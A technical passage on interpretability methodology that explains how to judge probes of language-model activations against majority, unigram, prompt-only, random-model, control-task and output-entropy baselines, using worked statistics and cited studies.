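A linear probe misses information that the model stores in a form no weighted sum can read. The usual alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes

softmax(W₂ × max(0, W₁h + c) + b)

where max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero. This step lets the probe combine coordinates in ways a linear probe can't. It also lets the probe do some of the model's work. If the activation holds two digits, a large enough MLP can learn to add them, and its success then says little about whether the model has added them.

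Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, compared three types of probe in small transformers that they trained from scratch to add three-digit numbers. The models had four layers and activations of width 256. Some read and wrote numbers one digit at a time. Others used a single token for each whole number, and two mixed versions used one format for the input and the other for the output. In the main experiment, the models wrote numbers with the units digit first so that they could compute each digit without looking ahead.

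The researchers recorded activations at the equals sign for 5,000 sums and used 80% of them for training. At every layer they trained separate probes for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the correct answer. The linear probe had ten classes, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units. The circular probe spaced the ten digits evenly around a circle, mapped the activation linearly to a point in the plane, and chose the digit with the closest angle. They repeated this for five trained copies of each model, which made 720 probes.

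In the models that wrote one digit at a time, the linear probe could recover the units digit, which was the next token, but its accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed near the chance rate of 10%. In the models that wrote whole numbers, the probe could recover all three digits by the last layer. The input format made little difference to this pattern.

The units result is partly guaranteed. These models have no normalisation layers, so their logits are an exact linear function of the final activation, and the models that both read and wrote single digits got every test sum right. But the last-layer argument doesn't cover a digit inside a whole-number token. A units digit of 8 corresponds to 100 tokens, from 8 to 998, and the unembedding matrix doesn't have to give them a shared direction. In the models that used whole numbers for both input and output, the MLP read the units digit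 much better than the linear probe. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that these models may store the units digit nonlinearly, and note that the models got it right only 86% of the time.

The MLP also found the tens and hundreds digits at above-chance rates in the middle layers of the models that read whole numbers and wrote digits. The signal was gone by the last layer, and the linear probe never found it. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the MLP was partly solving the sums itself. That is plausible, but the probes alone can't rule out that the models computed something briefly and then discarded it. The circular probe had the opposite weakness. It failed on the models that used whole numbers throughout, presumably because they didn't arrange the digits in a circle, even though they answered 85% of sums correctly.

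In a second experiment, new models wrote the digits in the usual order, starting with the hundreds. The first digit then depends on later ones. For example, in 347 + 285, the hundreds digit is 6 instead of 5 because the tens column carries a 1. The table shows the linear probe's final-layer accuracy on digits the model had not yet written, for models that wrote one digit at a time.

| Input format | Digit of the answer | Units written first | Hundreds written first |
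|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Second | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Single digits | Third | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | Second | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Whole numbers | Third | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The researchers attribute the increase to the carry, which the model needs for the first digit, but the carry can't be the whole explanation. If the digits are roughly uniform, a probe given only whether the tens column carries would predict the second (tens) digit correctly about 19% of the time, but the accuracies for that digit are 29% and 69%.

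In other settings, nonlinear probes often add little. In the medical study, an MLP improved AUROC by an average of 0.037 over a linear probe. The choice of random starting point can also inflate a nonlinear probe's score. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different starting points varied in quality, especially nonlinear ones, and that picking a good one on validation data also improved test results. Picking the starting point by its test score instead introduces the same bias as picking the best layer that way.

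A linear probe is by definition the right tool for finding the depth at which a linear map can recover the next token. An MLP probe trained on the same split is a useful comparison. If the MLP does much better, either the model stores the information nonlinearly or the MLP is computing the answer itself. A control task with arbitrary labels can show how much the MLP is able to memorise.

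## Majority and token-frequency baselines

The simplest baselines a probe must beat use only how often each token occurs. The majority baseline is the test accuracy of always predicting the most common training label. Using the most common test label instead would give the baseline information that the probe didn't have. The difference matters when two labels are nearly tied. If the training labels are 51% "is" and 49% "are", while the test labels are 48% "is" and 52% "are", the majority baseline is 48%, not 52%.

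Jon and Bojar (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for EvaCun 2025 Token Prediction Shared Task*, computed a majority baseline for a contest to restore missing words in Akkadian and Sumerian texts. They filled every gap with the most common training word in that language, which in Akkadian is *ina*, a preposition whose meanings include "in" and "on". This baseline was right 4% of the time, and their best single model was right 22.1% of the time. A vote among many versions of their models scored 37.7% when any of its top three guesses counted. That score should be compared with a baseline that guesses the three most common words, since three guesses would also be right more often than one.

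The unigram baseline covers such cases by using the whole list of training frequencies. Write f(v) for the share of training labels that are token v. The baseline then has three scores on the test set:

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of test labels equal to the token with the highest f. It is the same as the majority baseline.
- Top-k accuracy is the share of test labels among the k tokens with the highest f.
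- Cross-entropy is the average of −log f(label) over the test labels.

For top-1 accuracy, the baseline should always guess the most frequent token rather than draw guesses at random according to f. If three tokens have shares of 62%, 28% and 10%, random draws are right with probability 0.62² + 0.28² + 0.10², or 47%, which is much easier to beat than the 62% from always guessing the first token.

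The frequency baseline's cross-entropy is infinite if a test token never occurs in training, because the token's share f is 0. The usual fix is to add a small number to every token's count before computing the shares. With 105,000 training positions and a vocabulary of 152,000, adding one to each count would assign 59% of the probability to the added counts, which makes the baseline far too weak. Researchers can use the validation set to choose a smaller number.

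The frequencies also depend on how the model splits text into tokens, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) points out. A word that is one token for one model may be split by another into three tokens that are each more common. Each model therefore needs its own counts, and losses per token aren't directly comparable between models that tokenise differently.

### A probe with its weights at zero

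If all the weights in W are zero, the activation h drops out of softmax(Wh + b) and the probe outputs softmax(b) on every example. Call that fixed distribution q. The training loss becomes

− sum of f(v) × log q(v) over all tokens v

which is smallest when q equals f. The probe reaches this minimum when the constant for each token is log f(v). The best probe with zero weights is therefore the unigram baseline, and its top guess is the majority label.

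*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) describes the same split in a model's output layer. The prediction softmax(Wh + b) is proportional to exp(Wh) times exp(b), where the first factor depends on the context and the second doesn't.

Counting the labels is a safer way to compute the baseline than setting a trained probe's weights to zero, because the weights can encode token frequencies too. If the average activation is far from zero, a row of weights can raise its token's score on nearly every example. Meister and colleagues found that the output constants of their translation models hardly moved from their starting values during training, so those models must have stored token frequencies elsewhere.

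The same researchers started the constants at the log frequencies, and the models translated better early in training on five of six datasets. A probe can also start this way, with its weights at zero. Its training loss then begins at the unigram baseline and can fall further only if the weights use the activations.

The zero-weight solution is always available during training, so a fully trained probe can't have a higher training loss than the unigram baseline. If the training loss is higher, the optimiser stopped too early. If the activations contain nothing useful, a well-regularised probe should perform about as well as the baseline on the test set. For example, Ma and Rui found that probes for the token eight steps ahead in ordinary text did no better than unigram frequencies at any layer of three models.

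A probe may also score near the token-frequency baseline because it has barely started to learn. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that language models match unigram frequencies early in training, before they begin to use the previous token. A probe that scores near the baseline should therefore pass the fitting check at the last layer before anyone concludes that the activations are uninformative.

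A test loss above the baseline means that the probe would have done better by ignoring the activations, usually because it has overfitted the training data. Before concluding that the probe overfitted, the researcher should rule out two other causes. The test set may have a different mix of labels from the training set, or the split may link training labels to test labels, as happens with Yen's pairs of near-identical examples.

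Class weights can also push a probe's accuracy below the majority baseline. They make errors on rare labels count for more in training, so lower accuracy on common labels is expected. *SubTokenTest* (2026) uses class weights in probes that predict how many times each character occurs in a string. Most characters don't occur in a short string, so an unweighted probe could do well by always guessing zero. If the weights fully offset the label frequencies f, the best probe with W = 0 gives every class the same probability instead of reproducing f.

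*SubTokenTest* also describes shuffling the activations among the examples and retraining the probe, which has the same effect as shuffling the labels. If the retrained probe does clearly worse than the unigram baseline on the test set, the fitting procedure overfits.

### An invented example in full

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 positions where the model predicts "the", "a" or "an". The training and test labels have the same proportions.

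| Model's choice | Positions | Probe correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 620 | 558 | 90% |
| "a" | 280 | 140 | 50% |
| "an" | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 710 | 71.0% |

Always guessing "the" is right 620 times, so the majority baseline is 62.0% and the probe's margin is 9 points. How impressive that is depends on how much room the baseline leaves. It makes errors on 38% of the positions, so the probe removes

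(0.71 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.09 / 0.38

or about 24% of them. If the baseline had been 90%, a margin of 9 points would have removed nine tenths of the errors.

The balanced accuracy over the three tokens is much lower:

(0.90 + 0.50 + 0.12) / 3 = 50.7%

Always guessing "the" gets every case of "the" right and every case of the other two tokens wrong, so its average accuracy across the three tokens is 33.3%. The probe's overall accuracy of 71% doesn't show that it misses 88 of the 100 cases of "an". The probe is therefore nearly useless for detecting when the model predicts "an".

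Cross-entropy takes account of the probabilities that the probe assigns, as well as its top guess. Because the training and test proportions match, the unigram baseline's loss equals the entropy of the labels. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, this is

−(0.62 × log₂ 0.62 + 0.28 × log₂ 0.28 + 0.10 × log₂ 0.10) ≈ 1.27 bits

If the probe's loss is 1.02 bits, it gains 0.25 bits per position, a fifth of the total. Put another way, the probability it gives the right token is on average (as a geometric mean) about 19% higher than the baseline's. (Software usually reports loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts that to bits.)

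The researcher also needs to know how much these figures could vary by luck. For an observed accuracy p on n positions, the 95% Wilson interval, which Ma and Rui also use, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For an accuracy of p = 0.71 on n = 1,000 examples, the 95% Wilson interval is 68.1% to 73.7%. Unlike the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), the Wilson interval works well for small classes and never goes outside 0 to 100%. For "an", which the probe predicted correctly in 12 of 100 cases, the interval is 7% to 20%.

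An interval for the probe alone isn't the best way to judge its margin. The probe and the baseline face the same positions, and they agree on whether most of them are right or wrong. Only the disagreements are informative. The probe is right and the baseline wrong on 140 + 12 = 152 positions, and the baseline is right and the probe wrong on 620 − 558 = 62. If the two were equally accurate, the 214 disagreements should split about evenly, at 107 each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

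(152 − 62) / √(152 + 62) ≈ 6.2 standard deviations

A gap this large would occur by chance about once in a billion tries. The same counts give a 95% interval for the gap of 6.2 to 11.8 points. If the researcher had treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of positions, the interval would have been wider, at 4.9 to 13.1 points.

A paired test requires a record of which items each predictor got right. Ma and Rui hadn't stored one when they compared probes at two positions in the text, so they used an approximate interval that they describe as wider than the true paired interval. Saving one true-or-false value per item for each predictor avoids the need for this approximation.

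Both calculations assume that the 1,000 positions are independent, but positions from the same document are not. If the positions come from 50 documents, the researcher can draw 50 documents at random, allowing repeats, recompute the margin on that sample, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the margins gives an interval that accounts for the grouping by document. This method is called a cluster bootstrap. Ma and Rui applied it to pairs of prompts, with 10,000 resamples, in their experiments on replacing activations. The researcher's result would still show only that the probe beats token frequencies, since a predictor that sees the current word might also score 71%.

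### The baseline depends on the target

A baseline has to use the same kind of label as the probe. If the probe predicts the model's most probable token, token frequencies in the text are the wrong baseline, because the model's most probable token tends to be a common one.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, counted the tokens in English Wikipedia for four models. The ten most common tokens made up 23–25% of the text, depending on the model. They then cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and had each model predict the next token. About a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions were among the ten most common tokens.

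A baseline with ten guesses would therefore be right about 24% of the time for the text's next token and at least 33% of the time for Pythia's choice. The 33% is a lower bound because it uses the ten most common tokens in the text, which may not be the ten that Pythia chooses most often. A probe for Pythia's choice with a top-10 accuracy of 35% would beat the baseline for the text's next token by 11 points, but the baseline for Pythia's choice by at most 2.

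A model's top predictions can overrepresent common tokens even when its probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.3 at each of ten positions, and no other token more than 0.1. Its top prediction is "the" at all ten positions, but if the probabilities are accurate, "the" occurs at only about three of them.

Part of the gap in Gupta and colleagues' data may instead come from where they cut the text. Their Wikipedia percentages cover every token, including pieces from the middles of words, but they cut at word boundaries, where such pieces seldom come next. The top ten tokens might therefore make up more than 25% of the text's own next tokens at those cuts.

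*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) makes a cleaner comparison because it uses predictions and text from the same held-out set. The model's top predictions included about 11,600 distinct tokens, compared with 18,900 in the text, and they overused the frequent ones. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Pythia-12B in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. On logarithmic axes, the number of times the model predicted a token rose with the token's frequency in the corpus at a slope of 1.35. By that fit, if one token is ten times as common as another in the text, the model predicts it about 22 times as often.

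The two targets also have different ceilings. A probe for the model's choice can in principle reach 100% accuracy at the last layer, but a probe for the text's next token is unlikely to do much better than the model itself. The eight models that Macocco and colleagues tested on Wikipedia text had accuracies between 42.7% and 52.1%. A probe accuracy of 40% would therefore be close to the ceiling for the text's next token but far below it for the model's choice.

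For a probe that predicts the full output distribution, the right baseline is the average of the model's distributions over the training positions. A probe trained with cross-entropy would learn this average if its weights were fixed at zero and only its bias were trained, just as it would learn the label frequencies if each label were a single token. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average is close to the token frequencies in the text, even though the frequencies of the model's top predictions are not.

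### A separate baseline for each subset

Researchers often report how a probe does on part of the data, such as one template or one type of question. The mix of labels can differ greatly between parts, and the majority baseline changes with it. One of Kazei's probes predicts whether Qwen3-1.7B will answer a factual question correctly. Some of the questions concern events after the model's knowledge cutoff, roughly the date when its training data ends.

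| Questions | Number | Answered correctly | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| All | 784 | 30.0% | 70.0% |

A probe accuracy of 75% would be well above the baseline for obscure questions and below it for questions after the cutoff. A predictor that uses only a question's group can also beat the pooled baseline. If it predicts "correct" for well-known questions and "not correct" for the rest, it is right on 584 of the 784 questions, or 74.5%. That is 4.5 points above the pooled baseline, but the predictor only matches the majority baseline within each of the three groups. A next-token probe can gain accuracy in the same way by detecting prompt templates.

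Splitting the results by label can mislead in a different way. Where the model chose "the", always guessing "the" is right every time, so the probe's 90% in the invented example is below the baseline for that row. The share correct for one token is its recall, which means little without precision, the share of the probe's guesses of that token that are right.

When a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another, the most common label may differ between the two. Kazei uses the new dataset's most common label as the baseline, which is the stricter choice. The correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the majority baseline by an average of 18.9 points within each dataset and 15.2 points on new ones. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B fell below the baseline on average on new datasets. Some of that drop may come from the different mix of labels, because a probe's constants still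 reflect the label frequencies in its training set.

### When to replace accuracy

Accuracy with a majority baseline is enough when the labels are few and roughly balanced. Otherwise the best replacement depends on the question.

Balanced accuracy is suitable when rare labels matter as much as common ones. For example, Kazei's probe distinguishes refusals from wrong answers, which are much more common. Its balanced accuracy was 0.874, while always guessing "wrong" would give 0.5, so the probe clearly does more than predict the more common label. Balanced accuracy becomes erratic when there are many labels. In the invented example, a third of the score depends on 100 cases of "an", and over a whole vocabulary most tokens would have few test cases or none.

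AUROC suits two-way questions, such as whether the model will output "an" or something else. It depends on how the probe ranks the examples, regardless of the classification threshold. A predictor that ignores the activation gives every example the same score and gets 0.5 whatever the mix of labels, so the baseline doesn't need to be recomputed for each subset. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses AUROC to evaluate a probe that predicts whether a model will successfully combine the pieces of a split word. The same procedure scored between 0.49 and 0.52 with shuffled labels. Kazei's refusal probe reached an AUROC of 0.944.

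A probe can have a high AUROC but poor precision when the label is rare. Suppose the model outputs "an" at 10 of 1,000 positions, and a probe flags 9 of them along with 10% of the other 990. It then has 99 false positives, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

Cross-entropy is the natural metric for a full vocabulary, and it can detect information that accuracy misses. For example, suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the model chooses "are" on 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second. A probe that can distinguish them perfectly should still guess "are" every time, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as the majority baseline. But its loss is 0.72 bits, compared with 0.81 for the token-frequency baseline.

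*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this gain as V-information, where V is the set of allowed predictors. V-information is the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can achieve without the input, minus the lowest they can achieve with it. For linear probes, the first term is the loss of the unigram baseline. The definition requires V to include predictors that ignore the input. Linear probes meet this condition only if they have bias terms, because without them a probe with zero weights gives every token the same probability.

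True V-information is never negative, because a predictor in V may ignore the input, but an estimate of it can be negative if the probe has overfitted. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) recommends measuring the loss on held-out data and warns that overfitting matters most for the predictor that sees the input. A full-vocabulary probe has far more parameters to fit than the unigram baseline, which has one per token, so the measured gain is likely to understate what a linear map could extract from the activations, especially with little training data.

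## Baselines that see the prompt but not the model's computation

A probe can far outperform a token-frequency baseline without detecting anything the model computed. It may only be predicting what usually follows the current token, such as "the" after "of". Prompts built from templates can reveal even more about the answer, because one keyword may determine it.

Stronger baselines use some or all of the prompt. None of them can fully settle why a probe scores well. The prompt determines the model's output, so a powerful enough predictor could match any probe from the prompt alone, for example by running a copy of the model. In practice the baselines are simple, and each one tests a simple explanation for a high score.

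| Comparison | What it uses | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest successor | Current token | The probe has learned which tokens follow which |
| Probe on the input embedding | Current token's vector | The same, extended to similar tokens |
| Word-count classifier | The prompt's words, mostly without their order | Topic, template or keywords predict the label |
| Randomly initialised model | Activations of an untrained network | The architecture and the probe's own training are enough |
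| Control task | The trained model's activations, with arbitrary labels | The probe memorises a label for each word |
| Output entropy | The trained model's final probabilities | The model's general uncertainty predicts its behaviour |

Control tasks and output entropy depend on the trained model, but like prompt-only baselines, they guard against crediting the activations with too much.

### The commonest successor

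This baseline predicts the label that occurs most often with the current token in the training data. If the token never occurs there, the baseline predicts the most common label overall.

In the invented example with 1,000 positions, the probe scored 71.0% and always guessing "the" scored 62.0%. Suppose the current token is "is" or "was" at 200 of those positions, and the model usually continues with "a" there. For simplicity, the table groups all other current tokens together.

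| Current token | Positions | "the" | "a" | "an" | Guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "was" | 200 | 50 | 125 | 25 | "a" | 125 |
| Any other | 800 | 570 | 155 | 75 | "the" | 570 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 280 | 100 | | 695 |

The successor baseline scores 69.5%, so the probe's margin falls from 9 points to 1.5. Suppose that the probe alone is right on 90 positions and the baseline alone on 75. The paired test then gives

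(90 − 75) / √(90 + 75) ≈ 1.2 standard deviations

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. The 95% interval for the margin runs from −1.0 to 4.0 points, so the accuracies give no good evidence that the activation helps.

The loss results are a little more encouraging for the probe. Its loss is 1.02 bits, which is 0.25 bits below token frequencies (1.27) but only 0.14 bits below the successor baseline (1.16). If the 0.14-bit advantage holds up on more data, the activation contains information beyond the current token that shifts the probabilities but seldom changes the top guess.

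A table counted on the probe's own training set is weak for rare tokens, so it helps to count on more text.

### The input embedding

A researcher can also train the same kind of probe on layer 0, before the first layer has run. In many recent models the vector at layer 0 depends only on the current token, so even with unlimited data the probe could at best match the successor table. It can often beat the table when data is limited, because similar tokens have similar vectors. For example, a probe that has learned what follows "cabinet" can make a sensible guess after "cupboard".

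Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* how much the choice of a word-only baseline matters. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT, which reads the whole sentence, and compared them with probes that received only the word. One word-only baseline used fastText vectors, trained on a large amount of text, and another learned a vector for each word from the probe's training data alone.

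In English, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT, 0.39 with fastText and 0.64 with the vectors learned from scratch. BERT's advantage is therefore 0.16 or 0.41 bits, depending on the baseline. In six of the eleven languages, fastText did at least as well as BERT. A word's part of speech depends heavily on which word it is, and the next token in formulaic text may likewise depend heavily on the word before it.

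An embedding probe is nearly useless as a baseline when every prompt ends with the same token, such as a question mark. The embedding at the last position is then the same for every prompt, so the probe can only predict the majority label. These prompts need a baseline that also uses the earlier words.

### Word counts, and what they did to one probe's margin

The usual prompt-only baseline is a classifier on TF-IDF features, which count each word in the prompt and give less weight to words that occur in many prompts. Logistic regression then predicts the label from these weighted counts.

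Kazei used this baseline and three others to test probes on Qwen3-1.7B. The probes read the activation at the last prompt token, before the model began its answer. The model graded its own answers to the 784 factual questions, labelling 235 as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals.

The first baseline counted words and pairs of adjacent words. The second used eight numerical features of the question, such as its length and any year it named. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a human label for whether the question was well known, obscure or about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The table compares each probe at its best layer with the best of the four baselines.

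| Target | Majority | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Margin over majority | Margin over best prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 16.2 | 7.4 |
| The same, after the cutoff only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | 24.4 | 9.6 |
| Correct or not | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| The same, before the cutoff only | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 32.1 | 3.0 |
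| The same, obscure questions only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 13.8 | −2.5 |

For refusals, word counts were the strongest baseline and cut the probe's margin by about half, to 7.4 points, which is roughly four times the standard deviation between folds. All the refusals concerned events after the cutoff, so a recent year in the question is a strong clue that the model will refuse. When Kazei compared only questions about events after the cutoff, the margin was even larger.

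The correctness margin fell to 2.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.1 between folds. Among questions from before the cutoff, a margin of 32.1 points over the majority fell to 3.0. The best baseline for correctness had the human difficulty label, which a classifier would otherwise have to infer from the wording. Against the best baseline without that label, the margin over all questions was 4.5 points.

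The refusal probe did best at layer 28, where the stored activation is the normalised final one. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of", so the refusal label almost coincides with the model's first token, which a linear probe can recover from that activation by construction. The 7.4 points therefore show only that the model's output state predicts a refusal better than simple features of the question do. Results from earlier layers are more informative, and the probe's accuracy was already within one standard deviation of its peak from layer 16 onward.

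The probes' margins over the word-count baseline also depend on how the answers are labelled. Kazei had a Gemini-based research tool regrade the answers with web search. With the new labels, the refusal probe's margin fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, and the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. (He refitted the baseline for this comparison, so the 7.7 and 6.0 differ slightly from the figures in the table.) One likely reason for the change is that 38 answers that Qwen had labelled refusals were relabelled as wrong answers. Some answers open like a refusal and then assert something false, such as one claiming that the United States had no Attorney General in February 2025.

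Results also varied between models. The refusal probe beat the best prompt baseline by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama refused so often that always guessing "refusal" scored 91.9%. On two other question sets, with equal numbers of each label, Llama's correctness probe beat the best prompt baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Prompt baselines don't always account for a correctness probe's accuracy, but researchers have to compute them to find out whether they do.

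Kazei's paper is a single-author preprint. An automated audit flagged 22 of its 400 questions about events after the cutoff as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise. Questions from the same template can also end up in different folds, which Kazei thinks helps the prompt baselines at least as much as the probe. He also notes that a better text classifier could probably extract more from the questions, which would shrink the margins further.

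### A randomly initialised model

One baseline trains the same probe on the same prompts, but uses activations from a copy of the model with randomly reset weights. The copy's attention layers still mix earlier tokens into the last position, and its residual stream still carries the current token forward, so the probe may do well without using anything the original model learned.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared linear probes on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. For parts of speech, the probe scored 38.8% on the random model, 26 points above the majority baseline, and 89.6% on the trained one, so training accounts for 51 points. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the probe on the random model only matched the majority baseline of 78.3%, and the probe on the trained model reached 81.2%. Without these baselines, GPT-2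 would seem to encode coreference almost as well as parts of speech.

A baseline can reset all of the model's weights or only some of them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, and put an untrained network on top. Linear probes on this hybrid predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the trained model's two layers. The 38.8% from the other study isn't directly comparable with the hybrid's 96.3%, because the models and data differed, but trained word vectors evidently account for much of the difference.

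Resetting all of the model's weights tests whether a next-token probe needs the model to be trained at all. Resetting only the layers, while keeping the trained token embeddings, tests whether the probe needs the layers to be trained, which is closer to what most researchers want to know.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on random part-of-speech tags. They drew one tag for each word in the vocabulary, in the same proportions as the real tags, and used it wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

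| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags and memorised random ones far better, though the linear probe also memorised a good deal. The MLP's extra accuracy is therefore poor evidence of anything nonlinear in the activations. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly zeroes some of the probe's inputs during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

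In the article example, a control task would give each current token a fixed random label, so "of" might always be labeled "an" and "is" always "the". Because common tokens such as "of" occur so often, the mix of labels can vary considerably between random draws. Averaging over several draws and computing a majority baseline for each is safer.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks on several grounds:

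- The random tags remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it has the same tag everywhere.
- A lookup table solves the control task as well as anything can. It returns the stored tag for known words and the commonest tag for new ones.
- Selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

Their deeper objection is about what probing is for. They treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between activations and labels, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Apart from sampling error, a probe's loss can only underestimate this quantity, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the answer in the representation.

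The argument is sound for mutual information, but it also makes mutual information a poor target. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the activations for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about the model. They accept that researchers may care instead about how easily a probe can extract the information, and they call for a formal definition of that ease. They note that the paper that introduced V-information may already provide one. A next-token probe tests what a linear map can recover, so the restriction to linear maps is part of the question, and it remains useful to know how much such a probe can memorise.

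Li and colleagues found a practical problem with the control task when they ran it on both the trained and the random GPT-2. If control-task accuracy reflected only the probe, it would be the same whatever activations the probe reads.

| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |

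The prompting method has no separate classifier. Instead, it trains a set of vectors, placed before the input, that steer the model into outputting the label itself. It had the worst selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it did best when the methods were compared by their accuracy on real tags with the random model, where lower is better, because it barely beat the majority baseline. The two tests rank the methods differently because recognising a word is much easier from some activations than from others.

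Selectivity is therefore best for comparing probes on the same layer. Between layers, a change in selectivity may only mean that the current token has become harder to read. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first but 5.4 points more selective. Based on the difference in selectivity, they suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

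Later work has adapted the idea to avoid some of these problems. One adaptation splits the data by current token, so that the training and test sets share no current tokens. The probe can then only guess the random tags of the test tokens, so control accuracy falls to chance, and success on the real task can't come from memorised pairs.

Another adaptation keeps the real labels and shuffles them within groups. When labels are shuffled only among examples with the same current token, "a" still follows "is" as often as before, but the label no longer depends on the rest of the context. A probe trained on these labels can learn little more than the successor statistics. This also addresses the objection about ambiguity, since each token keeps its natural mix of labels. For templated prompts, shuffling among examples at the same position in the prompt shows how much of the score comes from position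 alone.

How to interpret a shuffle baseline depends on what was shuffled. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested a probe on areas of physics that were absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.750, compared with an average of 0.734 over 1,000 shuffles. They conclude that they haven't established generalisation to new areas. But shuffles that broke the link between activations and labels should have averaged about 0.5. The shuffles may have reassigned the physics areas instead, in which case the result would mean that holding out a real area is no harder than holding out a random group.

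### The model's own output entropy

The output can't serve as a baseline when the target is the model's choice of token, because it contains the answer, but it can when the target is a broader behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse or make a mistake. The simplest version trains a classifier to predict the behaviour from the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If this classifier does as well as the probe, there is little reason to read the activations.

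None of Kazei's baselines used the model's output. Output entropy might be a weak baseline for the refusals he studied, which were fluent and confident. The probability the model assigns to "As" as its first token would be much harder to beat, and could well match the refusal probe.

Mishra and colleagues included an entropy baseline. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the model has to find an object's kinetic energy, and the irrelevant detail is the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². A computer algebra system checked that the detail couldn't affect the answer. The researchers called a family "sensitive" if changing the detail reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which means dividing its probability by about 1.65 or more.

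The probe used layer 18 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions, to predict whether the family was sensitive. The researchers tested it on 70 sensitive and 65 stable families, holding out one family at a time.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Output entropy | 0.727 |
| Nine measurements combined, including entropy | 0.705 |
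| Comparison of the model's answers to two versions | 0.668 |
| Word counts | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 0.567 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.11 higher than that of word counts and 0.19 higher than that of the embedding probe. Those leads may be a little too large, since leave-one-out testing can push weak predictors below their true AUROC. The probe's lead over entropy is only 0.033. Mishra and colleagues scored both predictors on the same resampled families and found a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so they couldn't distinguish the two with 135 families. This doesn't show that the predictors are equal, because the interval includes a substantial lead for the probe.

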